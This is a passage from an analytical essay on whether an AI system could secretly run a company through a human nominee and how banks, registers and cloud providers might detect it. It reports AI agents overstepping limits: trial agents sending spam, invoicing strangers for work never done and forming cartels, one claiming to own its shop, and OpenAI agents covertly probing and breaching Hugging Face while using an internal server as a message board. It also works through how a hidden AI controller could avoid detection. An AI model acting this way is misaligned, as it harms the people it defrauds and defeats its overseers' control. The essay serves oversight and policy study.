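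The last candidate is programmatic access, where software connects to the account without a person using the website, but this is already routine. Al Bayan's *«جيه بي مورغان» يتهم شركات التكنولوجيا المالية بالضغط على أنظمته* relays figures from an internal JPMorgan memo obtained by CNBC, an American business channel. The bank received about 1.89 billion data requests in one June, and only 13 per cent came from something a customer had just done. Most came from intermediaries whose software collects account data on a schedule. These requests read data and don't move money, but they show that software access alone is weak evidence that an AI system controls the company.

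All four signs will probably get weaker as ordinary companies give their payments and bookkeeping to AI agents. It's hard to say how far this has gone. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* (June 2025) reported a survey by the outlet's research arm in which two-thirds of finance chiefs at large, highly automated companies were considering AI agents, compared with 11 per cent at companies that still did most of the work by hand. Companies considering an agent may not go on to trust it with their money, and Gong still rated autonomous cash management as "emerging" in August 2026. However, official figures may miss a lot of use. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) believe that people in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, though they give no figure.

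Comparing a company with its own past doesn't solve the problem. If an AI system has run Ana's company since the first day, the bank's baseline for the company is the AI's behaviour, so the bank has no change to notice. If a human owner gradually stops paying attention, the bank may notice a change, but it could look the same as when an attentive owner buys a bookkeeping agent.

### The banks' measures of October 2026

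Until recently, banks could mostly ignore whether a customer or the customer's software was issuing instructions. That changed after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act for a user, and some customers gave AI agents their banking passwords.

According to the law firm Hunton (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said between 13 and 20 October that they don't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts. In the same period, Wells Fargo instead wrote new terms, effective on 24 November, under which customers use agents at their own risk and are treated as having authorised every transaction an agent makes. Chase will apply a similar rule on authorisation from January 2027. The three that block agents still let approved services read account data, or plan to. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* adds that Bank of America has also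 taken the position that outside agents can't log in.

The banks cited security, and Schwab's chief executive doubted that anyone could control an outside agent. The banks also have a commercial interest in the restrictions. Hunton cites an estimate that they could lose $47 billion a year if agents automatically moved customers' idle money to accounts that paid more interest. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in the incidents that prompted the restrictions.

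Hunton writes that an agent using a customer's password is "indistinguishable from the customer" to the bank's systems, with the same permissions and no separate record of what it did. But a banking industry source told Reuters, as Gulf News reports, that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents, which would be impossible if Hunton's description were strictly true. Both accounts can be partly right, because a bank can't tell who typed a correct password but may learn a lot from the rest of the session.

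Nobody outside the banks knows how many agents get through. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports Schwab's chief executive as saying that his firm was stopping attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. The number could be this low because few customers use such agents or because Schwab misses most of them. The agents it catches are also popular consumer products, and Wang and colleagues found that current agents of this sort do little to appear human.

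The blocks could still make things harder for an AI controller. If it can't operate the bank account itself, it needs Ana to make the payments, which gives her a regular opportunity to refuse or to take the money. But the new terms at Chase and Wells Fargo treat whatever the agent does as the customer's own instruction, which may give the banks less reason to find out whether the customer gave one. Wells Fargo's terms also disclaim any duty to monitor what agents do, although a contract with a customer can't remove the bank's legal duty to look for money laundering.

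### Ninety true alarms among 30,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough. Suppose a country has 3 million companies, of which 100 are AI-controlled, and a test flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would raise 90 true alarms and 29,999 false ones, so only 0.3 per cent of the flagged companies would be AI-controlled.

In general, if A companies out of N are AI-controlled, and the test catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then the share of alarms that are true is

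sA / (sA + f(N − A)).

N − A is nearly 3 million, so the result depends almost entirely on f. If ordinary companies adopt AI agents until 20 per cent of them look automated enough to set off the alarm, the test will produce about 600,000 false alarms. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the test could wrongly flag only 90 companies, or about 3 in 100,000.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
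|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 599,980 | 0.015% |
| 1% | 90 | 29,999 | 0.3% |
| 0.003% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The industry estimates that roughly one in 20 ordinary money-laundering alerts is true. With the 1 per cent test, one in 334 alarms would be true, and with the 20 per cent test, about one in 6,700. If an analyst could settle ten alarms a day, the 30,000 alarms would occupy 14 analysts for a year, and the 600,000 would occupy more than 270. Ten a day is a guess and may be too high, because an invoice wouldn't show whether an AI controls the company.

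The figure of 100 is also invented, and the result depends on it. If 10,000 companies were AI-controlled, the share of true alarms at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would rise to 23 per cent. But many ordinary companies would probably then be using the same technology, which could raise the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 20 per cent, only 1.5 per cent of the alarms would be true.

A bank would gain little by combining these weak signs, because the tests for them would tend to make the same errors. A company that buys a bookkeeping agent may start to pay bills at night, quickly, at regular times and through software, so testing for all four would give the bank little more information than testing for one. Combining tests works very well when their errors are independent. If 100 of 3 million companies were AI-controlled, and two such tests each caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged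 1 per cent of the others, both tests would flag 81 AI-controlled companies and about 300 others. The share of flagged companies that were AI-controlled would rise from 0.3 per cent with one test to 21 per cent with both.

The session detectors appear to have false-alarm rates far below 1 per cent, but nobody has shown that the rates are low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent trials, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (a rule of thumb at 95 per cent confidence). Wang and colleagues had 546 human sessions and kept a fifth of them for testing, so even if none of those caused a false alarm, the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent. To show that the rate is no higher than 3 in 100,000, they would need about 100,000 human sessions without a false alarm, from a much wider range of people than students at one university.

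That rate would also have to be per company, not per session. A bookkeeper who logs in 250 times a year gives the detector 250 chances to raise a false alarm. At 3 in 100,000 per session, about 0.75 per cent of companies with entirely human staff would set off at least one alarm each year, and most alarms would again be false. The bank would have to assess each company's sessions over the whole year together.

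This may be less of a problem than the arithmetic suggests. *TRACK* (2026) describes models that look for money laundering across an account's whole history, and tests them on innocent accounts with increasing amounts of ordinary activity. Models that pick out the most telling transactions kept a low false-alarm rate as the history grew, but the scores from models that average over all transactions sometimes changed a lot. A well-designed model therefore needn't raise more alarms for a busy account than for a quiet one. But those models were trained on examples of laundering, and there seems to be no collection of confirmed AI-controlled companies on which to train an equivalent.

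### AI on the bank's side

Banks can also use AI to examine alerts. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, cites a study in which AI models produced 30 per cent fewer false alarms than traditional rules. It also cites a 2020 test at the Norwegian bank DNB, in which the model cut manual reviews by 51 per cent and detected 80 per cent of the suspicious cases.

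These gains are valuable to a bank with too many alerts to review, but they are far too small to make up for the low base rate. A 30 per cent reduction would cut the 30,000 false alarms to 21,000 and raise the share of alerts that are true from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. For half of all alerts to be true, false alarms would have to fall more than 300-fold.

More hopefully, AI might make thorough investigations cheap. *CyberAId* (2026) proposes a team of AI agents for payment firms that would map transactions across different payment systems, look for shell and nominee accounts, draft suspicious activity reports and let analysts replay suspicious flows. The design has no results yet. If such a team could study each of 30,000 companies as closely as a good detective would, a first test with many false alarms might be acceptable, because the closer study would remove them.

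How well this works depends on what is in the bank's files. More reading helps catch a launderer whose invoices don't match his shipments. Ana runs a real, lawful business, so her invoices match and the software finds nothing to flag. Rereading her file wouldn't show the bank's agents who told her what to buy, so they would have to ask her.

### Know Your Agent

Banks could require software to identify itself instead of guessing which customers are software. Proposals for this are called "Know Your Agent", after know-your-customer checks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes the aim as establishing which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority, in a form the other party can check at that moment. The American standards agency, NIST, has begun work on identity and authorisation for AI agents.

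Gong divides the idea into five checks:

- identity, meaning who operates the agent and which legal person stands behind it;
- capability, or what the agent can do;
- authority, or what it may do, such as how much it may spend;
- provenance, which links an action to the instruction and data behind it;
- recourse, meaning who can stop the agent or put things right.

An agent that can empty an account may have permission only to pay bills under €500, and today's banks often can't see that limit. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet*, an opinion piece by a product chief at a firm that sells identity checks, argues that better analysis of behaviour wouldn't help, because it might show that a purchase looks normal but not whether anyone authorised the agent to make it. He is right, although his firm has a commercial interest in the argument.

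An agent is hard to identify because it has no body and its software can be copied. People prove who they are with a face, a device or a secret, all tied to one person who can't be copied, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out. The schemes therefore give the agent a digital credential and tie that to its owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) criticises earlier systems because they could show that an agent was genuine but didn't connect its actions to a human who could be held liable. Blycha and colleagues make much the same criticism of the main protocols in use in 2026.

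China has built the most ambitious version. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system that was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, and some of the researchers work for the bodies that run it. A person proves their identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security and can then link agents to themselves. The ministry's service holds the person's identity, and a second agency holds the record of which agents belong to the same person. Neither can see the other's records, and businesses that deal with an agent can see neither. To identify the person, a legal authority must compel each agency in turn to disclose its records.

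Such a system could work well when an agent causes harm and the victim needs someone to sue, but it is less useful for finding a hidden controller. Linking an agent is currently voluntary under Chinese law, so unlinked agents don't appear. He and colleagues also expect people to sell their verified identities, as they have under every earlier real-name system. Since a person proves their identity only once, one paid stand-in could register any number of agents. The trace would then correctly identify the stand-in, who might not be responsible for what the agents did.

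Ana could link the AI system to herself without breaking any rule, and the record would look the same as if the system worked for her.

Other schemes also depend on agents declaring themselves. Wang and colleagues note that Web Bot Auth, which lets agents sign their requests to websites, is voluntary and that several of the agents they tested don't use it. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to Hunton. Registration alone doesn't guarantee that an agent exists. Gong cites research on an early blockchain registry in which many entries were placeholders with no working agent behind them.

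### Making undeclared automation a breach

One response is to require companies to tell their bank when software operates their accounts. Bank contracts already contain a similar rule. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that giving a password to an outside AI application violates standard bank terms. Customers have done it anyway, though banks usually seem to respond by blocking the agent.

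A stronger rule would help with the base rate, because honest companies that declared their agents would no longer be suspects. Suppose that 600,000 honest companies, 20 per cent of the 3 million, use AI agents for payments, and that 90 per cent of them declare this. (Britain's compulsory identity checks reached about 90 per cent of live companies in their first year.) That leaves 60,000 honest companies with undeclared agents. If no AI-controlled company declares, and a detector catches 90 of them and flags every undeclared agent, about 0.15 per cent of its alarms will be true. That is ten times the 0.015 per cent expected without declarations, but still far too low to guide investigations. For half the alarms to be true, all but 90 of the 600,000 honest companies would have to declare, a compliance rate of 99.985 per cent. If Blycha and colleagues are right that directors often don't know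 about the agents in their own companies, no penalty could achieve that.

The calculation also assumes that AI-controlled companies would break the rule, but they could easily comply. Ana could tell her bank that an AI agent handles the company's payments and bookkeeping. This would be true, and it would put her company among 540,000 honest ones that had said the same. Or she could keep making the payments by hand and have no automation to declare.

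A rule about automation therefore targets the wrong fact. The bank would learn more by asking who can refuse a payment that the software proposes, and when someone last did. Ana would then have to either admit that she never refuses or lie. Lying would be an offence that investigators could prove without first showing who controlled the company.

The rule is therefore more useful for investigating a company already under suspicion than for finding one. It would also place some burden on honest companies. A small firm could break the rule without knowing if an update added an AI feature to its accounting software, so the penalty for a first omission should probably be no more than a request to correct it.

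## A lawful business as cover

Investigations of companies usually begin with a suspected crime, so a company that commits none gives investigators little reason to ask who runs it. An AI system that needed a bank account, staff and an income might therefore avoid attention by running an honest business. The argument has three premises:

1. Anti-money-laundering rules look for the proceeds of predicate offences.
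2. A company that sells real services and pays its taxes has no such proceeds.
3. No other rule is likely to make anyone ask who controls it.

If all three are true, an honest company could have an AI controller for years without any authority having grounds to look for one.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is roughly right, because money laundering requires a predicate offence. The FATF asks countries to treat all serious offences, including tax crimes, as predicate offences. Britain counts every crime, and the United States uses a long list of specified crimes. Neither country makes it a crime to take business instructions from an AI system.

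The rules reach a little further than the proceeds of crime. An American bank must report a large enough transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, if the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. The bank doesn't have to know which crime it suspects. Rules against terrorist financing concern where money goes, so they apply to honestly earned money too. But neither rule would give a bank reason to report Ana's trading company, which pays real suppliers for real goods.

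The second premise is true by definition of a perfectly law-abiding company, but few companies obey every law. A company that evades sales tax or bills customers for work it hasn't done has criminal proceeds, even if most of its trade is genuine. Whether an AI system could avoid such offences for years is an empirical question.

The third premise has the most exceptions. Sanctions forbid dealing with listed people and companies, even when the money comes from a lawful source, and banks compare customers' names with the lists. This would catch Ana's company if it bought from a listed supplier, but it wouldn't reveal the AI system that instructs her, because no list includes one.

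False statements are a more serious exception. Lying to a bank or a register can be an offence even when the company's business is lawful, and money borrowed by lying is the proceeds of fraud. One false answer on a loan application could therefore create a predicate offence. Ana can avoid this only if her answers are true, and her answers on the standard ownership forms are true.

Licensing closes some trades to a company controlled by an AI system. A regulator that licenses an insurer or a payment firm vets its managers and keeps supervising them, and Ana might struggle to explain decisions she hadn't made. But a company doesn't need that sort of licence to sell translations or phone cases.

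Tax officials sometimes ask who really makes a company's decisions, because in many countries a company is taxable where its management takes place. They mostly ask this about companies that claim to be foreign. In an ordinary inspection, they check whether the company has reported all its income and whether its expenses are real, not who chose its suppliers. Auditors come closer to this question, since they have to understand how a company is managed and can question its directors. But Britain exempts most small companies from audit, and EU law doesn't require small companies to have one.

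The third premise is therefore fairly likely to hold for a small company in an unlicensed trade, but less likely as the company grows, borrows or enters regulated markets.

### LoPucki's case for crime

LoPucki expects AI controllers to prefer crime. He claims companies with no human controllers would have their greatest advantage there, for three reasons. They could be more ruthless than almost any human criminal. Threats of prison or disgrace wouldn't deter them, because no human would be in control. And an algorithm could copy itself into new companies, so if a court closed one, the others would keep running.

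LoPucki was answering Bayern, who had argued that an algorithm with its own company could do little that it couldn't already do through one willing human. LoPucki is right that doing without the human makes a difference, but that weakens his claim about companies that have to pass a bank's checks, because they need somebody like Ana, who may pity the victims, can go to prison and can't be copied. Her involvement removes much of the advantage an algorithm would have in crime, but hardly hinders an honest business.

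Being better at committing crimes also does not mean being better at hiding them. Suppose Ana's company sends out €50,000 of false invoices. Some of the recipients complain, a bank traces the payments, and the police charge Ana, which gives her a reason to talk. Now suppose the AI system has the same control over the company, but the company sells €50,000 of decent furniture instead. The customers are satisfied, the bank sees nothing unusual, and nobody calls the police.

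LoPucki writes that an algorithm could collect a ransom in bitcoin, but without a legal identity it couldn't use the money to rent property or open a bank account. It would first need companies to launder the money. Anti-money-laundering rules exist to catch laundering, which an honest business doesn't need to do.

LoPucki also argues that ownership disclosure would force such a company either to admit that an algorithm controls it or to fraudulently name a human. Investigators could then question that human, and he cites the finding in *The Puppet Masters* that front men usually confess when the police come after them. Ana is a third possibility, because she really owns the company. She might also confess that she only follows instructions, but the police would first need a reason to question her.

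Crime could still suit an AI system that needed a lot of money quickly, but one that could wait would have good reason to stay lawful. If both kinds existed, the authorities would mostly find the criminal ones and might conclude that most AI-controlled companies were criminal.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

The argument assumes that an AI system can run an honest business well enough to keep it going. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has run most of the public tests of this. In its newest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each thought up five businesses and tried to make money from real customers. The 15 businesses made 12 sales in total, and each lost between $18 and $503.

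The OpenAI model's businesses lost the least, an average of $89 each, and sold nothing. Anthropic's made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203, while Google's lost $256. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written digest entry, reports that each business started with $1,000 and that the trial lasted 77 hours. Its average losses match Andon Labs' figures, but it attributes all the revenue to Anthropic's model although one of Google's businesses also made a sale, so its other details may not be reliable.

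A similar trial a few months earlier went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The organisers voided all the invoices, which came to $12,431.

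Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna manages, has lasted much longer. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, and it once failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It did so only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

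Andon Labs also put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm, which had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 there before Andon Labs replaced it with an OpenAI model.

Of the real businesses in these trials, only the oldest is known to have made money regularly, and the models that ran it are now well out of date. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes this business, a small shop that a version of the company's model Claude ran in its San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs. The shop lost money in the first phase. Staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and for a while it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

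For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking costs and made them check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The extra procedures seem to have helped more than an AI "chief executive", which approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

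| Business | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | Loss | Owned the business, supplied the premises, stocked the shelves |
| Project Vend, second phase (2025) | Mostly profitable weeks | The same, and approved every purchase |
| Andon Market (April 2026) | About $13,000 lost in the first weeks | Signed the lease, supplied the money, served as legal employer, handled goods |
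| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents (September 2026) | No revenue | Supplied the money and computers, voided the invoices |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | All 15 at a loss | Set up the trial |

Humans supplied much of what a register or bank would check. A Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report says that Andon Labs obtained the permits for Andon Market, formally employs everyone who works there and makes sure they are paid when Luna cancels a shift. Fortune (2026) adds that Andon Labs built in protections for the workers. Luna's card came from Andon Labs, so the shop doesn't show whether an AI system could get a bank account for a company.

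The AI agents sometimes described their position wrongly. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, with a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that, in the first phase of Project Vend, Claude's instructions described it as the owner of the vending machine. An AI system can't legally own either business. If Luna repeated its claim on a bank's ownership form, the form would be false.

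### Could an AI system keep a business going?

These trials are not strong evidence either way on whether an AI system could found a company and keep it solvent without help. Hardly any human founder makes a profit in three days. The agents were also trying to make as much money as possible, whereas a business used as cover would only have to pay its bills.

Longer tests exist, but only in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and averages the final bank balance over five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI reports that suppliers in the simulation may cheat, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. It also reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, which is about four times the best model's balance.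 That balance wouldn't cover half of Ana's €36,000 fee, although a single vending business could hardly support a director.

In CEO-Bench, a harder test from Princeton, each model starts with $1 million and runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It has to use cancellations and complaints to infer what customers want. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went broke and that a simple set of fixed rules beat nearly all the models.

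Running costs are another obstacle. Bottleneck Labs' agents used about $2,800 of computing in three days and spent about $360 on everything else. The computing came to $400 per agent, or roughly $49,000 per agent a year at the same rate. That is still far less than in LoPucki's 2018 estimate, which was that the hardware for a sophisticated AI controller might cost $500,000 to $1 million.

Staying lawful may be harder for current systems than staying solvent. Qwen's invoices look like fraud. In Project Vend's second phase, Claude and its AI chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing a future price for onions, until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claude also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. According to an interview with Andon Labs' founders on Latent Space, agents in the company's tests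 have formed price cartels, and Claude once tried to call the FBI about a $2 daily charge on a vending machine, which could draw attention to a company's secret controller.

This makes the second premise the weakest for now. The company is supposed to escape notice because it breaks no laws, but today's AI systems break laws, apparently without detecting that they have done so, and people notice. One recipient of Grok's spam complained about it publicly. Humans were watching most of these trials closely and could correct mistakes before they did much harm. Ana would be the only person at her company able to do that, and she is paid to follow instructions.

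Small human-run businesses also break rules, and usually nobody investigates them. AI systems are also improving fast, and Project Vend went from losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year. But Project Vend didn't have to look for customers, because they worked in the same building. Luna benefited from publicity. *On Running a Real Business*, an account in Luna's voice written 13 days after the shop opened, concedes that novelty brings people in only once. A company that hid its AI controller couldn't use that novelty to attract even a first visit.

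An AI system would have better prospects in a business that already had customers, such as the online shop whose owner stopped reading the weekly summaries. The system would inherit suppliers, regular buyers and a good reputation. This seems a more likely route to a lawful AI-controlled company than a start-up, but none of the trials tested it.

### Where the first money comes from

A new company has to cover its costs before money comes in from customers. In the earlier example, Ana's company spent €396,000 a year on wages, stock, rent and computing. If it took three months for enough money to come in, the company would need €99,000 at the start.

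Banks call the origin of such money the source of funds. Under the FATF standard, they should ask about it where necessary, and they have most reason to ask in the first months, when the account has no history. A payment of €99,000 is hard to explain in a week-old account, but three years later it might be an ordinary month's sales. If Ana had previously earned a modest wage, the bank could reasonably ask how she came to have so much. Her passport doesn't answer that question, which is about the company's money and not its director's identity.

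| Origin | Typical records | Whom they lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Earned | Invoices, payments from customers, tax returns | The person who sold the work |
| Donated | A bank transfer, a letter confirming the gift | The donor |
| Borrowed | A loan agreement, a credit check, often a guarantee | The lender and the guarantor |
| Stolen | A victim's complaint, payments with no clear purpose | Whoever received the money |

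Earned money is the easiest to explain, but the trials suggest that an AI system would struggle to earn €99,000 from nothing. Until the company existed, the system would also have to sell its work in a person's name and through that person's account. Ana might sell the work as a freelancer, and would then owe tax on the income and have a legal claim to all of it. To the bank, she would look like a freelancer who had saved up to start a company, which is common and respectable.

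Investigators can trace a donation to a human who knows something about the company, as they could trace Andon Market's $100,000 to Andon Labs. LoPucki thinks people might pay to launch such companies for many reasons, including curiosity and a wish to escape liability. Somebody could give an algorithm a general goal, such as making money, and then surrender control. If the algorithm later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that its founder had intended it. But the founder's name would still be on the transfer, and a large gift from a stranger is the sort of thing a bank asks about. A founder who had given up control wouldn't be the beneficial owner, but could tell investigators who was.

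If the company seeks a loan, a second firm has its own reasons to ask questions. Luna has applied for credit, though with a real company behind it. Lenders often want a new company's director to guarantee the debt personally, which would put Ana's savings at risk and give her a strong reason to read the accounts. A nominee who didn't care would suit an AI system better, but lenders would presumably be less willing to accept one.

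Starting a lawful business with stolen money defeats the purpose of using it as cover. The theft is a predicate offence for money laundering, and the company holds the proceeds however honestly it trades afterwards. In many countries, profits derived from those proceeds also count as criminal. The victim also has a reason to look for the money. Stolen money is the only kind of starting capital for which anti-money-laundering rules work as their designers intended, although the thief may still get away with it if nobody traces the payment.

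None of these questions would come up for the online shop whose owner gradually stopped supervising it. The bank asked about its starting capital years ago, when a human still ran the shop, and received true answers.

### No confirmed case

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system secretly controlling a company. Open Ownership knew of none, and the AI-run businesses described above were all public experiments. LoPucki's criminal companies are hypothetical.

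How strong the lack of known cases is as evidence depends on how likely such a company is to be exposed. If N companies each have an independent chance d of public exposure by now, the chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − d)^N, as in the earlier calculation of nominees' loyalty. With 100 companies and a 1 per cent chance of exposure each, that is 37 per cent, so we could infer little from the lack of cases. With 1,000 companies it falls to about 0.004 per cent, and we could be confident that there weren't that many. But if each had only a 0.1 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that all 1,000 stay hidden would again be 37 per cent. Nobody knows d, but it should be much higher for companies that defraud people than for honest ones. The absence of cases is therefore fair evidence that AI-controlled companies aren't committing fraud on a large scale, but weak evidence about lawful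 ones.

The trials give a better reason to think secret AI-controlled companies are rare, at least among start-ups, because a company has to survive to stay hidden for long. They are weaker evidence about established companies whose owners have stopped paying attention. Such an owner may not think of the company as AI-controlled, and has no reason to report it.

Some cases might also have gone unrecognised. If the police traced a fraud to a paid director who had only received written instructions, they would probably conclude that her employer was a person they hadn't found.

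## Signals an AI controller would still leave

To tell an AI system from a reclusive human employer, an investigator would need evidence that only an AI system is likely to leave. An AI system has to run on a computer that somebody owns or rents. It has no personal use for money and can run many companies at once. It also needs a human to represent the company when someone visits in person. All of this can leave traces, but banks and registers collect few of them today.

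### Paying for computing power

A company can use an AI system by subscribing to a model that a developer runs, renting machines from a cloud provider to run a model on, or buying its own machines. A subscription or rental produces a regular bill for as long as the system runs the company. Each of Bottleneck Labs' agents would have used about $49,000 a year. At that rate, the AI system that instructs Ana might cost more than she does.

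The company's payments for computing would appear in its bank statements and accounts, and the provider would have invoices showing how much computing the company bought. Ownership registers record none of this. A bank sees each payment and who received it, but customer due diligence rules don't require it to treat a computing bill as evidence of who controls the customer.

The computing bill would be more informative when compared with the rest of the business. Suppose Ana's company sells furniture, pays €96,000 a year to Ana and two freelancers, and spends €45,000 on computing. Few small furniture sellers would spend that much on computing today, but a software company of the same size might, and so might a furniture seller that had bought an AI system to answer its customers. As more companies buy such systems, a €45,000 bill will become less unusual.

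The company may have no bill for running the AI system. Some models have public weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run them. If such a model ran on machines the company already owned, the only regular cost would be electricity. Or the person who first set up the system might still pay for it from a private account. The company's bank wouldn't see that payment, but an investigator who found it would have the name of a human who knew a great deal about the system.

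### What the developer's logs contain

When a company uses a hosted model, the developer's computers receive every instruction and produce every answer. If Ana's company rented a warehouse, the logs might show the system comparing three buildings, choosing one and telling Ana to sign the lease, with no message from a human. Such logs are much better evidence than a bank statement because they show who made the decision and whether anyone objected.

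Even a complete log of an AI system's activity could make a human-run company look AI-controlled. A human might have chosen a warehouse by phone and left the system to do the paperwork. A log without human messages might also come from a program that only sorts invoices while the owner runs the business. Someone would have to read enough of the log to see what the system was deciding, then find out whether anyone was giving orders outside the log.

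The information is also split between firms. An AI developer can hold the text of the decisions but may know its customer only by an email address and a payment card. A cloud provider knows how many machines its customer rents and for how long, but doesn't normally inspect what runs on them. The bank has a copy of Ana's passport but doesn't have the developer's or the cloud provider's records.

No ownership or KYC rule requires anyone to collect these logs. Police could demand them with a court order, but would first need to know which developer to ask. Developers delete logs after a time, and some business customers can arrange for the developer to keep none. If the company ran a model with public weights on its own machines, the only logs would be its own, and the AI system might control them.

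### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Logs help only if somebody looks at them. Some evidence on this comes from 2026, when AI agents reached external computer systems without permission.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July, it reported a break-in. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents had been probing Hugging Face's accounts and infrastructure since 13 May.

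OpenAI trained and ran these agents, so nobody was in a better position to notice. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what happened from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 8 May an agent found that it could leave files on an internal server, and others soon began using the server as a message board. OpenAI seems to have discovered this on 4 July, 57 days after the first agent wrote to the server, when the agents' activity overloaded it and caused an outage. By then the agents had had indirect access to the internet for 39 days.

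Hugging Face was much quicker to notice the main attack. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Hugging Face presumably worked from its own access records, since it had already identified and revoked the login credentials that the attackers used. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Willison writes that OpenAI made the connection through the credentials. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some that its agents had obtained, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

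AISI's security staff likewise caught their own agents' unauthorised actions in July by noticing unusual network traffic. In both cases, the people who found out were running the agents or defending the computers under attack, and no bank or company register was involved.

A break-in has a victim, so it is easier to notice than a quiet business. Hugging Face had records of who was allowed to do what, so it could detect an intruder without knowing whether it was a person or a program. It also had a strong reason to investigate, because Cross reports that the attack forced it to rebuild about a third of its systems. Ana's customers and suppliers get what they paid for, so they have no damage to investigate.

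A quiet business is more like the two months of probing than the attack. The agents were doing something forbidden on the computers of one of the world's leading AI developers, yet they were discovered only because of an outage. A business that broke no rules would presumably be harder to notice, but it might last for years, giving the people around it more time to become curious.

These cases show that a provider can have the relevant records for weeks without recognising what is in them. Because the cases were all solved, they can't show how many such agents go unnoticed.

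### Customer checks for cloud computing

Governments could require cloud providers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. When the US Commerce Department consulted on the idea in 2021, respondents said that providers collected no standard set of information before opening an account, although they normally required an email address and a means of payment.

By 2025, AI systems could already do much of the work of renting computers. In AISI's RepliBench tests, models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency payments. The same models failed the know-your-customer test, so an identity check would probably have stopped them from renting computers without human help.

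The main American proposal is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 29 January 2024. It would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The bureau was mainly worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack someone and quickly move to new ones.

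The proposed test for a customer's beneficial owners resembles those for banks and registers. It covers anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the customer or has substantial control over it, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Providers would also keep records that could be more useful than the owners' names. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the American digital rights group CDT, lists credit card numbers, cryptocurrency wallets, phone numbers, and the internet address, date and time of every login. CDT objected that providers would have to hold this data for long periods. Its concern is reasonable, since almost all the data would belong to customers who had done nothing wrong.

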